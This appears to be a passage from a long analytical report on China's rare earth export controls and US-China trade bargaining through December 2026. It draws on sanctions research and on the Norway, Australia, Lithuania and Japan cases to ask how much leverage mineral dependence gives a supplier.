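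The most ambitious part covered goods made outside China. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the value. They would also need one if they had used Chinese technology to extract or process the rare earths. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reported that applicants would have had to submit all their documents in Chinese. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with American technology, and had used it to keep chips from Huawei.

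Most of the October rules had not taken effect when China suspended them, so they served almost entirely as a threat. Trump responded by threatening a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. After he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to resume buying American soybeans. The United States withdrew its threats, suspended the 50 percent rule for a year, and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, which reduced its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. In November China also suspended the December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

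Each side kept some of its restrictions. Trump said that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would stay off the Chinese market. That restriction was a weaker threat than before, because China had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). China kept the April 2025 licences. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals, but China instead introduced a more convenient kind of licence.

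### From the Beijing summit to December 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States wanted a steadier flow of rare earths, while China wanted jet engines, chips and a change in American policy on Taiwan. Texas Public Radio's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of what they agreed. The White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of farm goods a year until 2028, a figure that China did not confirm. Both governments mentioned an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, but only China mentioned an American guarantee to supply engines and engine parts.

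*Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China* (Tekin, 2026) reports that the White House said China would address American concerns about mineral shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China promised less, saying that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use.

China's magnet exports to the United States remained below normal in 2026, averaging about 504 tonnes a month, 19% less than in 2024 (The Business Times, *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet*, 2026). Its magnet exports worldwide reached a record in the first half of the year (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026), even though it had newly restricted sales to Japan in January. Weak world demand therefore doesn't explain the American shortfall.

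Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended their truce by only two months, to January 10, 2027. China had proposed a much longer extension, but the United States had opposed it, according to Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε καθεστώς χαμηλών δασμών ύψους 60 δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων*. After the visit, they agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly toys and household goods from China and farm products from the United States. By November they had not put the cuts into effect.

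American restrictions then began to grow again. A rule in force since November 19 deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they can't import the chips. Sellers of advanced chips now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers.

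China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17. A week later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, it instead extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% rate for China. A ministry spokesman said China "reserves the right to take necessary measures" (Voice of America, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Could potential US tariffs put the US-China trade truce at risk?* (The Star, 2026) expected the truce to survive if the new tariffs stayed at or below 20%.

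This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling those minerals to American military users | In force |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths and magnets | In force |
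| China's October 2025 rules, including the 0.1% rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| American limits on data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| American 20% tariff over excess capacity | Planned |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

### What applicants for licences report

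Most evidence on how the licences work comes from business groups. In September 2025 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China found that members had obtained only 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). The chamber surveyed 131 companies that November. According to Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning*, 40% of them said approvals took longer than the official 45 days, and 40% said the controls had added more than two months to deliveries. One company expected extra costs of more than €250 million.

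American companies had similar problems after the truce. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026) reports results from 175 members of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China. Chinese export controls and sanctions had affected 36% of the 158 members that answered the question about them. Of 49 companies that rated their access to controlled items, 63% called it fair. Some rare earths remained nearly unobtainable, and the council's president named samarium magnets and yttrium among the hardest materials to get.

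These surveys are better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are. Companies with a grievance are more likely to reply, and the groups that run the surveys lobby for easier trade. Even if the 49 companies were a random sample, the margin of error on that 63% would be about 14 percentage points. The customs data are better evidence on quantities, and they show a persistent but moderate American shortfall in magnets.

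The surveys are more informative about how the licences keep buyers dependent by making it hard for them to build up the stocks they lacked when the controls began. China's newer general licences cover repeated shipments for a year, but they base the amount on the customer's past purchases and cap it each quarter. A carmaker that normally uses 10 tonnes of magnets a quarter can't easily buy 15 and store the rest. In 2025, Chinese officials also warned foreign companies that they might be cut off if they stockpiled rare earths.

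Applicants also have to reveal a lot about their business. Johnson's *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls* reports that officials have asked some for sensitive information such as product specifications. Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks* (2025) reported that 11% of companies in the European Chamber's November survey were worried about disclosing intellectual property. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks China can use the applications to map foreign supply chains and find the next place to apply pressure. This resembles the surveillance Farrell and Newman described in banking, and China gets the information even if it approves every licence.

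American licensing also harms American exporters. Of the 72 companies in Sullivan's survey that answered a question about the effects of American controls, 61% had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 31 companies, in which 27% of respondents reported Chinese retaliation in their sector for slow American licences, including in rare earth approvals. That is only a handful of companies, but it suggests that officials may be responding to delays with delays of their own, without announcing it.

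China has kept its export controls in place without losing revenue from rare earths. It earned $584 million from exports of rare earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026, up 46%, even though it shipped 8.7% less, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per kilogram therefore rose from $7.57 to $12.15, though a changing mix of products may explain some of the increase.

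### China's case for its controls

China describes its controls as lawful, necessary for national security and not aimed at any country. It also presents many of them as responses to American restrictions, and the dates mostly support this. The United States restricted chips before China restricted gallium, and China's October 2025 rules came ten days after the American 50 percent rule. The European Chamber (2026), which has no reason to favour China's version because its members lost money, also concluded that the United States was first to turn controls meant for weapons into tools of trade strategy.

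Rare earths have military uses, and many countries license exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The claim of equal treatment is less convincing, because the December 2024 ban named the United States and in 2026 magnets flowed freely to most other countries. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg before the September summit that China hoped to offer more licences as a bargaining chip. A government can't use licences that way if it decides each one only on whether the goods might end up in a weapon. The controls can comply with Chinese law and still be a means of pressure, as American chip controls were when Washington traded away its limits on the H20.

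### Why Washington gave ground

In its concessions to China, the United States cut tariffs in May and October 2025, let exports of design software and engine parts resume, allowed sales of the H20 chip, and suspended the 50 percent rule. It also introduced few new export controls between mid-2025 and November 2026. People attribute these concessions to the need for minerals, the loss of farm exports, falling financial markets, or Trump's wish for a deal.

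Minerals best explain the London exchange. Washington had restricted software and engine parts after magnets failed to arrive, and it lifted the restrictions as magnet shipments resumed. Financial markets had little reason to demand this, and farmers had no reason to. Minerals also help explain why the United States suspended the 50 percent rule in return for a delay to China's October rules. *US business group says some critical minerals are ‘nearly unobtainable’ from China* (2026), a Reuters report, credits China's dominance in minerals with bringing both countries to at least a temporary truce.

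The magnet shortages explain the Geneva agreement less well. The 115-percentage-point tariff cut was by far the largest American concession, and it came before most of the factory stoppages. The 145% tariff was already blocking much of the trade between the two countries, at great cost to American importers. The stock market had fallen about 12% in the four trading days after April 2, and a sell-off in government bonds had helped persuade Trump to pause his tariffs on most other countries. Washington would probably have lowered the tariffs on China even if the United States had made all its own magnets.

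Markets probably mattered in October too. American shares fell 2.7% on the day Trump threatened the 100% tariff, and two days later he said everything would be fine with China. But investors were also reacting to the danger of losing Chinese rare earths, so part of the market's influence came indirectly from China's control of those minerals.

China also had leverage as a buyer of American farm exports. It had bought almost no American soybeans for months before Busan, and farmers are an important constituency for Trump. Farm purchases are also prominent in the American accounts of the 2025 and 2026 deals. However, Ziady notes in *US and China agree to cut tariffs on $60 billion* that China left soybeans out of its tariff cuts in September 2026 and Washington signed anyway. Farm sales may explain what Washington asked for in return better than they explain why it made concessions.

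Trump's liking for deals could explain nearly everything, so this explanation is hard to test. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the consultancy Teneo, told NPR that Trump portrays himself as a master negotiator. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. But if Trump had mainly wanted agreement, he would probably have accepted China's offer of a longer truce, and he would not have announced new tariffs within days of a summit.

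Minerals probably gave China a narrow kind of leverage. They helped it reverse recent American measures and may have discouraged new ones for a little over a year. They did not secure Blackwell chips, an end to the controls on chipmaking equipment, or any announced change in policy on Taiwan, nor did they prevent the data-centre rule.

### Inferring causes from one dispute

China restricted mineral exports when Trump raised tariffs. At those times, share prices also fell, soybean sales were at risk and both leaders wanted a way out of the dispute. All four explanations therefore predict concessions in the same months.

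This makes the timing of a concession weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a need for minerals and a wish for a deal are at first equally likely explanations for the London exchange. If minerals were the cause, the chance that the software limits would end as the magnets returned might be 90%. But a president who just wanted a deal might well have arranged the same swap, so suppose the chance in that case is 60%. Seeing the swap then moves the odds from 1:1 to 90:60, which raises the probability that minerals were the cause from 50% to only 60%.

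Evidence about the decisions themselves would be more useful, such as records of what officials feared and which options they rejected. For now there are mostly public statements, which both governments make partly to influence the next round of talks.

China's controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony brought no visible American concession in 2023 and 2024, while its magnet controls brought several within months. This fits the idea that concessions depend on short-term damage, since magnets were the input whose loss could quickly stop a car plant. But Joe Biden was president for the first set of controls and Trump for the second, and Trump had far more to concede because he had raised tariffs to 145%.

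## Comparing many trade disputes

The effect of economic pressure in a single dispute is hard to separate from the effect of a president's temperament or a bad week on the stock market. These other influences should partly cancel out across hundreds of disputes. Political scientists' estimates of how often economic pressure works range from about one case in twenty to more than half, largely because the researchers count different things.

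### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 episodes, which gave 204 observations because some had several targets, goals or phases, and judged 70 of the observations (34%) successful. They scored each one from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called 9 or more a success, which requires at least 3 on both scales. A 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the government partly achieved.

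Sanctions succeeded most often when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner. They worked in 51% of those cases, but in only about 30% of cases where the goal was regime change or a major policy change.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes reported in an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and accepted five of them as successes. That edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990.

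| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Britain's recapture of the Falklands, 1982 |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo, 1973 |
| A commercial dispute, not a political one | 6 | Compensation for property that Mexico seized, 1938 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 | American pressure on the Netherlands over Indonesia, 1948 |
| Success | 5 | Canada's decision not to move its embassy to Jerusalem, 1979 |

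Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the pressure came before the concession, and no other explanation is more credible. If a government gives way while facing both an embargo and an advancing army, Hufbauer and colleagues may give the embargo part of the credit, while Pape gives it none. His test suits a government that wants to know whether it can rely on economic pressure alone, but it is too strict for deciding whether dependence gives a supplier any influence.

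Both counts also depend on historical judgement. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 while the United States was refusing to help stop a run on the pound. The book's earlier edition counts this as a success for American pressure, but Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet nuclear threat. Many historians would agree with the book. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the book's authors, disputed Pape's recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

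Pape doesn't deny that economic pressure works in bargaining over trade. By his definitions, the tariff cuts of 2025 would be the outcome of a trade war, so the low success rate he found for sanctions doesn't apply to them, though it would apply to a Chinese attempt to change American policy on Taiwan.

Researchers also disagree about whether heavier losses make a target more likely to give way. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average when they succeeded and 1.6% when they failed, excluding Iraq as an extreme case. Pape found no significant relationship, and noted that Iraq had lost 48% of its income without giving in. But he had only five clear successes left, so his test was unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed. In both studies, national losses as large as economists predict from a mineral cut-off often failed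 to move a government. The failed sanctions cost their targets slightly more, on average, than the 1.5% of GDP in the International Monetary Fund's stress scenario for rare earths.

### Threats that are never carried out

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a study of imposed sanctions misses it. Suppose 100 governments receive the same threat. Forty have little at stake and give in at once. The other 60 refuse, and 10 of them give in after sanctions begin. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find 10 successes in 60, or 17%, although the pressure worked on half of the 100 governments.

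*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which sanctions were threatened or imposed. In 567 of them, sanctions were threatened but never imposed. The target gave way at least partly in 384 cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes too raises the total to 576, which is 41% of all cases, or 56% of the 1,024 whose outcome the researchers could establish.

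Of those 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions began. The success rate was 46% in the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat and 37% in the 845 cases in which sanctions went ahead. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Leaving out the cases that ended with a threat would lower the overall success rate from 41% to 37%.

The true bias could be much larger, because TIES can include only threats that somebody reported. The researchers searched newspapers and news digests, which rarely record what ministers tell each other in private. They also left out most standing threats, such as the American law that threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism, because it would be absurd to count every country that doesn't sponsor terrorism as a success. But a supplier's power may consist largely of threats that nobody needs to state, and TIES would miss those.

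Other biases make threats look more effective than they are. Governments tend to pick disputes they expect to win, and some targets would have changed their policy anyway. The cases also aren't all independent, since 71 of them came from a single American campaign to exempt US citizens from the International Criminal Court. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues say that studies disagree about what makes sanctions work in part because of selection bias and because results change with the choice of statistical model.

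TIES also contains little about China. The United States was the main country applying pressure in 48% of the cases. China is not among the top five, and India, in fifth place, has only 34 cases. The newer Global Sanctions Database lists 1,547 sanctions up to 2023, according to Veetil, but it doesn't cover threats that never led to sanctions.

### Trade and votes at the United Nations

Hirschman expected small countries to lean towards a dominant trading partner even if it made no threats. Pape proposed looking for this effect in landlocked states, which might adjust their policies to suit a powerful neighbour before it asked. Most researchers have instead looked for it in United Nations General Assembly votes, because nearly every country votes on the same resolutions.

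The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps studied how African and Latin American countries voted from 1992 to 2006 on resolutions condemning human rights abuses in particular countries. China consistently opposes such resolutions. In *No Strings Attached?* (The Diplomat, 2013), they report that countries trading more with China became more likely to abstain or vote against them, including some, such as Costa Rica, with a long record of supporting human rights. They think China may not have intended this.

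*Foreign policy and trade*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that a 1% increase in trade with China brought a country's votes 0.02% closer to China's, so even doubling trade would move them by only a percent or two. A typical increase in the trade's importance to the partner country had a larger effect, raising agreement by 12%. Flores-Macías and Kreps caution that these votes are not binding, so a country gives up little by changing them.

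Two earlier studies had found no such effect. According to The Journalist's Resource, Robert Ross concluded in 2006 that economic cooperation between two countries doesn't mean their UN votes converge, and Scott Kastner found no link in 2010 between economic ties with China and agreement with its policies. Flores-Macías and Kreps reply that such studies focused too narrowly on Southeast Asia and particular cases.

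Trade and votes could also move together because politics affects trade. *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, a 2026 paper, finds that American imports from a country rise when it wins a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Lower duties and more federal purchasing contribute to the increase, which is concentrated among countries whose votes could be swayed. A researcher who saw only the trade and the votes might conclude that dependence had produced the agreement, when the United States had partly secured it by increasing trade.

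In *International Friends and Enemies*, Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020) looked for changes in dependence that politics did not cause. They measured a country's exposure to China as the percentage change in its real income when Chinese productivity rises by 1%, including effects that reach it through other countries. They compared changes in exposure with changes in UN voting for 119 countries between 1980 and 2010. When a country's exposure rose by one standard deviation more than average, its voting moved towards China's by an extra 0.26 standard deviations.

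The causal test starts from world trade in 1980 and calculates how each country's exposure would have changed if Chinese productivity had doubled and nothing else had changed. Political ties that developed after 1980 can't have influenced this prediction. Using only the predicted part of the change in exposure roughly doubled the estimated effect. Older ties could still have shaped trade in 1980, but the main result held after accounting for each country's initial agreement with China.

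A second test uses the falling cost of air freight. Germany and Japan are far closer by air than by sea, so cheaper flights helped their trade more than trade between two countries linked by a short sea route. Pairs of countries whose exposure rose for this reason also became closer politically, on measures that included votes, alliances and rivalries.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that economic ties can change political alignment. The effect is limited, since changes in exposure explain only about 5% of the variation in how countries' votes moved relative to China's. Trade volume was a poor substitute for exposure, and once Kleinman and colleagues controlled for exposure, growth in trade with China was associated with slightly less agreement.

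These results could arise without leverage, however. In the study's model, a country supports its partner without being threatened, because it gains when the partner grows. A government that votes with China because it wants Chinese growth to continue would look the same as one that fears losing the Chinese market.

### Norway, Australia and Lithuania

The pressure is easier to identify when China has openly punished a country. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. China froze political relations and restricted imports of Norwegian fish. *Too big to fault?* compares Norway's exports with those of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that resembled Norway before the prize. By this estimate, Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports to China from 2011 to 2013, including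 $125 million to $176 million in fish. The total is less than 0.1% of Norway's GDP over those years.

Norwegian exports to China still rose by more than 50% from 2010 to 2014, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott*. The two findings are compatible because the Chinese market was growing quickly and Norway's exports had recovered by 2014.

Norway nevertheless changed its behaviour. Immediately after the prize, its UN votes on human rights moved closer to China's. In 2014 its prime minister refused to meet the Dalai Lama, and the foreign minister, Børge Brende, said that Norway needed to focus on its relationship with China, according to ChinaFile. Relations returned to normal in December 2016, after Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

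Australia held out under broader pressure. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of the country's coal, beef, timber and lobster. China did not restrict iron ore, because Australia supplied about 60% of China's iron ore imports. Josh Frydenberg, then Australia's treasurer, said in September 2021 that sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over a year, while sales of them elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Barley and coal producers found other buyers fairly easily, but winemakers lost most of their largest export market.

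In November 2020 the Chinese embassy circulated a list of 14 complaints, including Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G network. Australia kept the ban, and in 2021 it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A new government took a softer tone from 2022 and suspended a trade complaint over barley. China removed most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

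In November 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, although most countries insist on "Taipei". Lithuanian goods then stopped clearing Chinese customs. Only about 1% of Lithuania's exports went directly to China, so China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, which threatened far more of Lithuania's trade. Lithuania's president said in January 2022 that the name had been a mistake, but the government kept it. The European Union took the case to the World Trade Organization, and Taiwan offered Lithuania investment and credit.

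Norway moved furthest toward China's position even though its losses were tiny, so the size of the losses doesn't explain the difference. China wanted less from Norway, which could improve relations by skipping a meeting and changing a few votes. Australia would have had to give up security policies, and Lithuania would have had to back down publicly over Taiwan. This fits the higher success rate that Hufbauer and colleagues found for modest demands. But three well-known disputes are a poor sample, because they leave out countries that quietly avoided offending China.

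### When the supplier refuses to sell

China pressured Norway and Australia by refusing to buy their goods, and mostly did the same to Lithuania. Its rare earth controls instead restrict what it sells. A lost customer is usually easier to replace than an essential part, so the small losses in these three countries are not evidence that a supply cut-off would do little immediate damage.

Hufbauer and colleagues report that trade restrictions without financial sanctions succeeded in 10 of 40 cases. This figure combines limits on exports with limits on imports, so it doesn't show whether withholding goods works better than refusing to buy them. The TIES dataset records the two separately, and researchers could use it to compare them.

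The closest precedent for withholding a vital supply from the United States is the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted it as a success, while Pape counted it as a failure because the United States and the Netherlands refused to change their policies towards Israel and the embargo ended anyway. Japan, which relied far more on Middle Eastern oil than the United States did, called on Israel in November 1973 to withdraw from occupied territory, and Arab producers then exempted Japan from further cuts. If China cut off mineral exports, it might likewise win more concessions from American allies than from the United States.

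Most of the sanctions record comes from disputes between much less equal economies than the United States and China. In the median case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's historical test also mostly covers large countries acting against small ones. Norway and Lithuania could do little to hurt China in return, but the United States could respond to China's 2025 magnet controls by withholding chip-design software and engine parts. A success rate of a third or a half is therefore probably too high for Chinese demands that the United States seriously opposes.

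## How long it takes to replace a supplier

A supplier loses its leverage once the buyer finds another source or learns to do without the product. Germany replaced Russian gas fairly quickly because many other countries sell gas. Rare earths have far fewer sellers, and Japan still gets most of its supply from China despite trying to reduce its reliance since 2010.

### The collision of 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain and on September 19 extended his detention. According to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, Japanese companies reported that rare earth shipments from China stopped on September 21. Japan released the captain on September 25. Some shipments resumed within days, but traders reported delays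 until mid-November.

China denied restricting exports. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) reports that Japan's trade ministry surveyed importers that October, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, by Amy King and Shiro Armstrong (East Asia Forum, 2013), questioned whether there had been a ban at all, although the story had become a standard example of Chinese coercion. Sceptics point out that Japanese customs records show no clear drop in imports, and that China had cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72% in July, two months before the collision.

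The customs records are too coarse to show whether China halted shipments. They give monthly totals that mix cheap cerium with expensive dysprosium, and a rise in price can hide a fall in tonnage. The captain was released only four days after the reported halt, and four days account for about 13% of a month's trade. Smuggled material may also have filled some of the gap. The survey is better evidence, even though the companies had reason to overstate the problem, and in 2012 the Chinese newspaper People's Daily more or less acknowledged that China had halted shipments. It therefore seems likely that there was a short, undeclared halt and that the quota cut explains more of the lasting shortage.

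China got the captain back, but rare earths may not have been a major reason. Few factories could have run out of material in four days, and China had also detained four Japanese citizens and suspended official exchanges. Japan conceded nothing in the larger dispute over who owns the islands.

Prices peaked long after the dispute. Dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026). In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China's quotas two years later.

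### What Japan achieved in fifteen years

Japan put together a package of 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion, to develop mines abroad, build stockpiles and use less rare earth. In an early round of subsidies, the trade ministry supported 160 projects. Vekasi counts 65 that aimed to use less rare earth or find substitutes, 62 for recycling, 26 for experiments and assessing facilities, and only seven for finding new supplies. The IEA credits such measures with cutting Japan's total demand for rare earths to 30% below its 2010 level.

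The most important new supplier was Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. In 2011, the Japanese state agency JOGMEC and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports by weight fell from over 90% to about 60% by early 2018.

Vekasi used monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 to test whether the reported ban caused this shift. Japan's imports became more diverse after the ban, even after accounting for prices and quotas. American imports showed no such effect, although American buyers faced the same quotas and similar prices. Her test can't separate the ban from other things that changed in Japan then, including the subsidies, but the subsidies were largely a response to the ban. The comparison suggests that Japan diversified more because of political fear than because of scarcity.

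Progress then stalled. China still supplied 63% of Japan's rare earth metal imports in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026). Japan had planned to reduce China's share to below 50% by the end of 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports, but in January 2026 it was about 76%. A single month with low total imports doesn't prove a reversal, but the figure gives no sign that Japan met its target.

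Even the 63% figure may understate Japan's dependence on China. Another 32% of Japan's rare earth metals came from Vietnam, and some of that material was mined in China. If all of it had been, China would have been the direct or indirect source of 95% of the metals. The true share is probably well below that, and neither figure includes the oxides that Lynas sells.

Japan also made much less progress with heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Lynas began separating them only in 2025, fourteen years after the first Japanese investment. But no one had committed money for that work until JOGMEC did in 2023, so much of the delay came before it was funded. Lynas already had a mine and a refinery by then, and needed about two years to add the new stage.

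### China's controls on Japan in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence and justify a military response. On January 6, 2026, China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they might strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February it blacklisted 20 Japanese organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 on a watch list.

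Japan could still buy finished magnets. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*, compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. Magnet shipments to Japan were 50% above average. Dysprosium metal shipments were 13% above average and terbium metal shipments were 52% below, though both were within their earlier range.

These figures don't rule out a shortage among Japan's own magnet makers, because they include two months from before the controls and leave out oxides and other compounds. ThreatCluster's *China's Rare Earth Export Curbs Impact Japan's Supply Chain* (2026), an automated digest of Nikkei and Bloomberg reports, says that China exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan in May and that the shortage had disrupted magnet production.

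The evidence suggests that China kept selling Japan finished magnets while holding back ingredients that Japan needs to make its own. This threat is narrower than the one Japan faced in 2010, since Lynas can now supply the light rare earths, which make up most of a magnet's rare earth content. But it affects Japan's magnet makers, which are the main alternative to China's. A Japanese official quoted by Keen and Georges (2026) put Japan's share of the world's advanced magnets and alloys at about 15%, second only to China's. A shortage in Japan therefore makes it harder for American and European companies to leave their Chinese suppliers.

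### The American programme

The United States began a serious effort to replace Chinese rare earths only after the magnet shortage of 2025. That July the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, for a stake of about 15%. MP stopped sending its ore to China that year. Sanderson puts total federal commitments to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026 at almost $3 billion in shares, loans and grants.

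The Defense Department also guaranteed MP a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the mixture of light rare earths used in most strong magnets. When the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. At $73, roughly what neodymium oxide sold for in 2025, it would owe $37 a kilogram, or $37 million for every 1,000 tonnes. Prices rose above $110 in February 2026, and the guarantee costs nothing at that level. However, China's production quotas largely determine the market price, so the guarantee could become expensive again if China decided to produce more.

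Some factories have opened quickly. General Motors signed a binding contract in January 2023 with the American arm of Vacuumschmelze, a German magnet maker, and the American company's South Carolina factory opened in 2025. MP plans to open a second, much larger magnet factory in 2028. An analyst told Keen and Georges that no notable new capacity for heavy rare earths would arrive outside China before 2027.

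Companies have announced American plants that could produce up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030. The United States bought about 7,500 tonnes from China in 2024, not counting magnets inside motors and other goods. Some of the plants will probably never open for lack of rare earth metal. Together they would need about 15,000 tonnes of it a year, and turning refined oxides into metal is one of the worst bottlenecks outside China.

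Under a $12 billion public-private plan, the government is also building a reserve of critical minerals, including some rare earths, for civilian industry (Industrial Info, 2026).

### Why refining and magnets lag behind mining

China's share is lowest in mining, where other countries also plan to add the most capacity. The IEA figures below cover the rare earths used in magnets. The last two columns are for countries outside China in 2035.

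| Stage | China's share, 2024 | Demand that existing plants could meet, with planned expansions | Output if announced projects also open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% | over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | 94% | well below 20% | about 18,000 tonnes |

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects that China's share of refining will fall from 85% in 2025 to 70% in 2035 if planned refineries open on schedule. In the trade model of Clayton and colleagues, with an elasticity of 3, losing China as a supplier would then multiply costs by 1.83 instead of 2.58. China could therefore lose a good deal of leverage while keeping most of the market. But the projection for magnets is much worse, and a country with a refinery but no magnet factory would still have to buy magnets from China.

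A new mine can sell its ore to China, as Mountain Pass did for years. But a new refinery outside China has little hope of selling there, because China charges import duties and value-added tax on refined oxides and metals. The refinery has to find customers who would otherwise buy Chinese material.

Refineries and magnet makers also need knowledge that is hard to buy. Engineers must know how rare earth elements divide between liquids at each separation step, and magnet makers learn much of their craft by trial and error. China has restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. Few companies outside China make the specialised equipment, and buyers can wait several years for it.

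Then the product has to satisfy customers. A motor maker tests a new magnet before relying on it, and usually before signing a long contract. Banks are reluctant to lend for a factory without such contracts, so a company can need a working plant to win the orders that would pay for it.

The greatest danger is that Chinese producers will undercut a new plant once it opens. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told Keen and Georges that Chinese refined compounds are five to six times cheaper than those the West now produces. Chinese magnet makers also get a 13% tax refund on materials when they export, but foreign magnet makers that buy the same materials from China do not.

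Suppose a refinery outside China needs $100 a kilogram to cover its costs, including the cost of building it. The price is $110 during a dispute, but investors see an even chance that it will drop to $70 after the dispute ends. The price they expect is

0.5 × $110 + 0.5 × $70 = $90

so they won't build, even though the refinery would be profitable at today's price. China doesn't have to flood the market on purpose for this to happen. The mere possibility that it will expand its quotas can be enough.

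### Whether each use weakens the lever

Many economists would expect Chinese export restrictions to be self-defeating, because high prices encourage other countries to produce more and buyers to use less. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* that China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports led to a surge of innovation around the world. Schymik and Virananda, two of the researchers, add that exports from industries using rare earths grew outside China. If that pattern holds, a restriction meant to favour Chinese manufacturers can strengthen their competitors instead.

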